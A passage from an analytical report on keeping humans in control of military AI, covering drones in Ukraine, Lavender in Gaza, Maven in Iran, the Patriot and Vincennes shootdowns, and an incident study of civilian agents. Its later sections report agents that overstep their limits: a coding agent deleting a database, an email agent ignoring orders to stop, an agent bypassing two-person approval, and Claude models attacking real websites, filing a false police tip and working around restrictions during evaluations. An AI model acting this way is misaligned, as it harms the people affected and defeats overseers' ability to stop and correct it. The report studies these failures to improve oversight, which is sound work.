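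Ukraine is also testing weapons that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that its forces were testing them in Russian-annexed Crimea, although Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. Meduza reports that nobody has reported deaths from these tests. This is weak evidence that nobody was killed, because a drone without a communications link sends back no pictures, and Ukrainian investigators can't visit Crimea to examine what it hit.

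### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli officers who used AI in Gaza could refuse a target, but people dispute how much thought they gave to each one. The army used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel recommended buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender helped identify people suspected of belonging to armed groups.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

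At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If 10% were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who shouldn't have been on it. Checking that each target was a man would have found few of them. (The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.)

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

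Kahn and colleagues partly support the army. Citing a later article by Dwoskin (2024), they write that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders accepted. But they say so in a footnote, call the controversy beyond the scope of their paper, and don't give a review time. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, by contrast, treats rubber-stamping in Gaza as something observers have already seen.

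Both versions could be true of different units or weeks. Twenty seconds could also be the length of only the last of several checks, in which case it would not show how long the whole review took. The officers were anonymous, but their account is harder to dismiss because they were describing their own conduct. The army has records that could settle the question, but it also has an obvious interest in the answer.

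If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important decision was where to set the threshold for suspicion. In an invented example, a system scores people by how closely they resemble known militants. With a strict threshold, it lists 1,000 people, 5% of them wrongly, which makes 50 errors. If a commander loosens the threshold, it lists 4,000 people, 15% of them wrongly, which makes 600 errors. The commander gets four times as many targets but 12 times as many errors. An officer who then spends an hour checking each name may still miss many of the errors with only the information the software has already used.

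On this account, commanders decided how much error to accept, the officers who reviewed individual names worked within that decision, and the software did not escape anyone's control. A dispute about how many seconds each review took can distract from the commanders' decision.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used its Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that it delivered information to senior commanders within minutes rather than the hours or days this used to take. US Central Command claimed more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy also puts the pace at up to 1,000 targets a day.

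A thousand targets in a day works out at one every 86 seconds. That would be an alarming pace for a single team reviewing them one after another, but 50 teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each target. The staff could also have prepared many of the targets before the war. If 900 came from existing lists, even 20 teams would have almost five hours for each of the other 100.

Preparing targets early gives people more time to think, but the information goes out of date. A barracks may have become a shelter since an analyst last looked at it. Somebody has to check each old target again shortly before the strike, and a fast campaign is likely to leave little time for this second check. To judge the supervision, an outsider would need to know how long that check took and how many targets it removed. Neither can be worked out from the 86-second figure, nor can the number of targets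 Maven helped to find.

A Ukrainian system called Avengers analyses video from drones and cameras and flags up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. At that rate, it flags one about every 50 seconds. Whether people can check them all carefully depends on staffing. If each check takes five minutes, 12,000 checks take 1,000 hours, which is a normal week's work for 25 people. An army that could spare only five trained analysts would have to skip most of the checks or rush them.

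However, armies buy this software partly to reduce their staff. Before the Iran war, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues describe the gain as a hundredfold cut in the time needed for accurate targeting, but the figure may refer to labour rather than elapsed time, since the number of staff also fell about a hundredfold.

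If each of these staffs worked in two 12-hour shifts and handled 1,000 targets in a day, the staff of 2,000 would have 24 hours of human work available for each target, and the staff of 20 would have a little over 14 minutes. Much of the difference is probably clerical work, such as searching files and copying coordinates, which software can take over without any loss of judgment. But some of the 2,000 people may have noticed mistakes while doing it. The comparison doesn't show whether the smaller staff made more errors.

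Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asks, in the same Gulf News article, what kind of supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgment instead of just approving the machine's recommendations. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the answer depends on whether operators can check the evidence themselves. Reports from the Iran war describe how fast information reached commanders, but a commander who receives a recommendation in two minutes may not also receive the imagery behind it.

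### Better hit rates and fewer people at risk

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from last-mile guidance. CSIS reports that it raised the success rate of drone strikes in Ukraine from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that crews who once needed eight or nine drones per target now often need one or two. The two claims are consistent, since a 12% success rate means about eight attempts per success on average and a 75% rate means 1.3. But both are based on what soldiers and manufacturers told the same researchers, so they aren't independent evidence.

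The size of the gain depends on how often pilots succeed without guidance. CSIS describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, but its ranges, 10–20% without guidance and 70–80% with it, imply a gain of between 3.5 and eight times. Highly skilled pilots succeeded in 30–50% of their missions without guidance, so reaching the same 70–80% would be an improvement of between 1.4 and 2.7 times. Much of the benefit may therefore come from helping ordinary soldiers hit targets about as often as experts do, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

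Guided and unguided drones were not assigned to crews at random, so the comparison may overstate how much the software helps. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year, and these may have gone mainly to the best units or been saved for clear targets. Some of the manufacturers CSIS interviewed also sell the software. Still, some of the improvement is probably real, because the reported effect is large and jammers do block the pilot's signal in the last few hundred metres, where the software can steer without it.

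A higher hit rate doesn't make the choice of target any better. Suppose pilots pick the wrong vehicle 2% of the time. Then 100 unguided drones with a 15% success rate would hit 0.3 wrong vehicles on average, and 100 guided drones with a 75% success rate would hit 1.5. In both cases, 2% of the hits are mistakes. But a pilot who needs eight attempts to hit a vehicle also gets several more looks at it, and might notice the mistake before a drone hits.

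Protecting soldiers is a strong reason to use autonomous weapons. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and that evacuating the wounded now takes 24 to 72 hours. Fedorov wants to remove drone operators from the battlefield. However, the best examples so far of machines protecting soldiers involved remote control. People in safe locations controlled the ground robots that held Ukrainian front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025. Human operators also controlled the machines throughout the December 2024 assault near Lyptsi, which used dozens of ground vehicles and drones and no infantry.

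An army can therefore protect many of its soldiers without letting software choose targets. Jamming weakens this argument because it can cut the link that remote operators need. A person may also have no time to decide whether to shoot down an incoming drone. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy drones without approval for each one, and The Cipher Brief argues that insisting on approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents. The article gives no figures, but the argument is plausible when the target has nobody on board.

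### Errors that nobody counts

There are several reported success rates from these wars but hardly any error rates. An army has good reason to count the vehicles it destroys, since it needs to know how many the enemy has left. Counting mistaken strikes requires investigators, access to the site and a willingness to publish embarrassing results. The main exception is the 10% error rate reported for Israel's Lavender system, which comes from anonymous officers.

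The Zaporizhzhia strike is a single case, so it does not show how often autonomous drones kill civilians. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing them in the area since May, but the number of flights is unknown, and the three deaths could have come in ten flights or a thousand. Piloted Russian drones also kill civilians. Nobody can tell whether removing the pilot made these attacks more or less dangerous to bystanders without comparing how often each kind of drone kills civilians when attacking similar targets in similar places.

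Nearly everyone who supplies this evidence has an interest in how people interpret it. Drone makers want sales, Ukraine wants tighter controls on the chips that reach Russia, and Central Command wants its campaign to look effective. Their claims may still be true, but statements that go against a source's own interest deserve more weight. Nvidia, for example, confirmed that the photographs showed its product, although it probably didn't want to be linked to the attack.

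Attacks by drones without a communications link are harder to investigate. Small Wars Journal notes that they may leave no operator logs or video feeds. The only record of what the software recognised may be on the onboard computer, which the drone destroys when it works as intended. The wrecks best suited to study come from drones that failed to explode, and these may not be typical. A protected recorder like an airliner's could help, but it would add weight and cost to a weapon that sells partly because it is cheap, and the enemy would often find the recorder first.

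### Control lost and control given up

In two of these cases, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia, someone deliberately gave up human control before launch, though people describe many of the cases as a loss of control.

| Case | What people decided | What happened to control during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Last-mile guidance under jamming | The individual target | The enemy cut the link after lock-on |
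| V2U group, May 2025 | A planned mission | Lost, if no operator redirected the drones |
| Bakhmut, 2024 | The area | The team chose to have no link |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A gas station and the types of object to attack | The builders left out the link |
| Lavender in Gaza | The cut-off for suspicion, and then each target | Officers kept it, but how well they used it is in dispute |
| Maven in Iran | Each strike, under US policy | Commanders kept it, but the time per target is unknown |

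The difference affects which remedies would work. A more robust radio or a rule to break off when the link fails would help a pilot whose drone flies into jamming. Neither would have changed anything near Bakhmut, where the team wanted the drones to attack unsupervised, or in Zaporizhzhia, where the drones had no link. In those cases, only different orders or a different design would have kept a person in control. Similarly, an extra button for rejecting targets wouldn't help an Israeli officer whose commanders had already accepted a high rate of error.

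The line between losing human control and choosing to give it up isn't always sharp. A commander who sends guided drones into an area full of jammers expects to lose contact, so the loss is partly a choice. A headquarters that cuts its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20 may not intend to weaken its checks, and may not notice that it has until a strike goes wrong.

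## Accident investigations and incident records

After a mistaken attack, official investigators can question the crew and read the weapon's recordings. Reporters covering Ukraine, Gaza and Iran could rarely do this. Two of the best-documented cases, from 1988 and 2003, predate the large language models that today's agents use. In both, a crew using a highly automated air-defence system had minutes at most to identify what was flying towards them.

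### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. As the aircraft began to descend, the battery's radar displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and fired in self-defence.

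The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. The Patriot's software recognised missiles partly by flight path. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

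The crew had about a minute to decide, which is hard to reconcile with the ten seconds or less that Americans for Responsible Innovation reports for the engagement. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms.

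The board listed eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded it, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without that equipment, the battery's crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace. An encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented the attack, and a delay in firing probably would have too. The attack therefore required at least two failures together, and a test of either the radar or the aircraft alone could have missed the danger.

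In April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the dead pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, identified three shortcomings. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share enough information. The Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

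In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, and more than half of its warnings would have been wrong despite its correctly identifying 99.975% of friendly flights. Patriots actually shot down two friendly aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties, and these made up 18% of the 11 targets in the board's summary. At that rate, a test with 3,000 friendly flights would have had an 86% chance of producing no such error.

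The board still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since it probably stopped all nine missiles. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training. These additions seem essential, because the operators who shot down the Tornado had already made the decision to fire themselves, and more control would not have helped them much without better information and some practice at doubting the system.

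### What the Vincennes's system recorded

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat from the air.

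Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support that account. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type. The radar operators could not tell how big the aircraft was. Aegis did, however, have data that contradicted the crew's beliefs.

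| | What crew members reported | What the system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 7,800 feet and falling | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| IFF code | A military code, 1100 | Only a civilian code, 6760 |
| Type of aircraft | F-14 fighter | None, until a crew member entered "F-14" |

The F-14 label probably came from an instrument set to the wrong range. An operator checked the airliner's IFF codes on a separate indicator but left the indicator's range set to the airport for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew away. Iranian military aircraft also used that airport, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried a reply from one on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague added that label to the aircraft on the large shared display. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. The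 captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the aircraft remained labeled as an F-14.

In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although the readout at that station must have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him, and later testified, "I reacted to people". The large displays could not show altitude. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led crew members to distort the data to fit what they expected, an effect the experts called "scenario fulfillment". Several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner had climbed past that height well before the ship fired, and fell back through it 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

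The reviewers disagreed about how much the correct data would have changed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and a military aircraft could send a civilian code. Iranian military aircraft had been known to send such codes and to follow civilian routes.

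Crowe was right that the data did not prove the aircraft was an airliner, but the data would have removed two of the captain's main reasons for firing, the military code and the dive. He would still have had other reasons, including the aircraft's course towards his ship and its failure to answer the crew's radio warnings. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, some crew members took the aircraft for a civilian flight, and their captain judged it no threat. But he was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

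Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at over 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims. Without the tapes, Crowe's account might have lasted. Investigators could reconstruct which buttons many operators had pressed, but not which ones the captain and his two most senior advisers had pressed. The Navy was also investigating its own officers, and Iran had not supplied the airliner's flight recorder.

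### Two crews, opposite mistakes

The Patriot crew had instructions to trust their system, and they shot down the Tornado after the software misclassified it. The Vincennes crew shot down the airliner after relying on spoken reports that their system's data contradicted. Instructions like the Patriot crew's might have saved the airliner. Telling crews to trust human judgment over the machine might have saved the Tornado, but it would have given the Vincennes crew no reason to check their readouts.

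The contrast is imperfect because the Vincennes crew's error is better described as choosing the wrong one of two machine readings, and then defending it, than as knowingly overruling Aegis. The key crew members did not look at Aegis's altitude data, and the crew also trusted a machine too much when they relied on the indicator that gave them the military code.

Both crews also treated silence as a sign of hostility. The Tornado could not answer because its equipment had failed. The airliner's pilot was probably too busy climbing to monitor the distress frequency, and the warnings did not clearly identify which aircraft they were meant for. If jamming silences friendly and enemy aircraft equally often, a missing reply is not evidence of which side an aircraft is on. Software that treats silence as evidence of a threat would then need different settings in a jammed area.

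### Soldiers as the baseline

Soldiers misidentify targets even without software. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

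Ramos thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants a person to make every lethal decision in close ground combat. Ramos argues that such fighting requires judgments about intent and context that computers cannot make. The case supports the claim about software better than the claim about human judgment. It shows that a well-trained leader with good communications can be wrong when every source agrees, but not whether a machine would have done worse.

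The available figures can't settle the comparison either. In one week of July 1988, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air traffic control centre in the region. That rate would give about 92,000 flights in a year, roughly how long US warships had been escorting tankers there. One airliner shot down in 92,000 flights looks more than four times better than the Patriots' two aircraft in 41,000 sorties. But many of the airliners flew too high to seem threatening or never approached a warship. People decided to fire on both the airliner and the Tornado, and three accidents are too few to rule out chance.

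A fair test would give people, software and the two together the same cases, information and time. It would have to count missed threats as well as wrong attacks, because a crew could avoid hitting friendly aircraft by never firing. Recorded engagements could supply some of the cases, but testers should not rely on famous accidents. People got those cases wrong, so software would look good by comparison even if it failed on thousands of ordinary flights. The test would also need an opponent who tries to fool the people and the software in turn, because a decoy that deceives one may not deceive the other.

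### Twelve ways that agents fail their users

No comparable inquiry into a military AI agent is public, so the best records of modern agents are mostly civilian. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) analyses 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026, drawn from two public databases. It defines agents broadly, including everything from chatbots to coding agents that act alone. In 453 incidents, a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, which the researchers call low autonomy. In the other 242, the agent took the lead and acted by itself between points of human involvement.

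They sorted the failures into 12 modes, and one incident can belong to several.

| Failure mode | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 35% |
| User can't tell where information came from | 224 | 18% |
| Nobody notices the error before it has an effect | 152 | 25% |
| User doesn't know what role the agent has, or that it is an AI | 88 | 28% |
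| User can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 44% |
| Failure is visible but there is no time to stop it | 60 | 90% |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 23% |
| User becomes dependent on the agent | 54 | 9% |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 64% |
| Attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 40% |
| Nobody can undo or repair the result | 42 | 48% |
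| User can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 50% |

The failures in the sixth row are the closest to the timing problem in combat. They make up 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in roughly nine seconds. It used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to destroy data.

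Case records like this one can prove that a mechanism is real and show how its causes combine. Here, the damage required a broad permission, a fast agent and backups within the agent's reach. The records can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody counted the times that similar agents worked safely. Journalists also choose which failures to report, and companies may never disclose those they catch themselves. The study also missed some cases that were in the databases. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had skipped, 23 qualified, which suggests that they missed about 230 in all. All 23 fit the existing categories.

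Wang and colleagues' main conclusion is that what a person can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the agent is set up, not only on the model. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Without permission to buy anything, the same model could only have returned a list. In another case, a woman used her phone to order an agent to stop deleting messages from her email account. It carried on, and had deleted more than 200 by the time she could reach her computer and shut it down.

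An approval step can also fail because of how an agent's access is set up. Amazon required two people to sign off on changes to live systems. When an engineer assigned the company's Kiro agent to fix a bug, the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule. It then deleted and recreated part of the system, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. An army that requires two officers to approve a strike could have the same problem if a planning agent acts with one officer's credentials.

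The conclusion is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. The researchers compared different incidents rather than the same model doing the same task under two set-ups, an experiment they propose as future work. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products. An army could run the experiment cheaply in an exercise by giving one planning agent the same task with and without permission to issue orders.

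### Claude on real websites

Some incidents come from developers' tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had accessed real systems during security evaluations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin the review that led to the disclosure until 23 July.

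The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs and that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Armed forces often train on the same software they use in operations, so an agent that mistakes one for the other could be dangerous. The number of transcripts can't be used to calculate a useful failure rate, because most of them presumably gave the model no chance to attack anything.

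*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a wider set of cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

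In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". A person who learns of an action two months later cannot stop it, even with a reliable stop button.

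These cases partly support Wang and colleagues. The accidental internet connection was a fault in the set-up, and a properly closed environment would have contained the models. But the tendency to work around restrictions comes from the models themselves, and another model in the same environment might have stopped and asked.

### Which of the six failures have happened

Sahoo's six failures of control have an uneven record outside the laboratory.

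| Failure | Closest civilian case | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Misread order | Operator buys eggs when asked to find them | Well |
| Absorbed correction | Email agent continues after orders to stop | Partly: no sign that it replanned around the order |
| Belief that resists correction | No clear case | – |
| Small steps that add up | Vending agent gives discounts and free stock for three weeks until the business fails | Fairly well, though the losses were only money |
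| Operator's outdated picture | Nobody notices a trading agent's queued transfers until about $106,200 has gone | Partly: an attacker had planted the instructions |
| Distrust that spreads through a group | None; the study excluded failures purely among agents | – |

None of the six failures has been publicly documented in a military agent that plans and delegates. The closest candidate is a group of Russian V2U drones that reportedly left their planned mission in 2025, but an operator may have redirected them. In older military cases, people failed in some similar ways. The Vincennes crew kept identifying an aircraft as an F-14 despite contrary evidence, much as an agent might keep relying on a stored belief.

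The lack of military cases is weak evidence that such agents are safe. The Pentagon launched Agent Network only in June 2026, and armed forces rarely publish their mistakes. An absorbed correction would also be easy to overlook.

Wang and colleagues found that neither database records how autonomous an agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to ask for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. Military incident reports would be more useful if they included all four, along with what the commander's screen showed, which the Vincennes tapes did not record. The Senate's draft defence bill would require reports of incidents with autonomous weapons, but it may not cover a planning agent that recommends a wrong target, because the agent is not a weapon.
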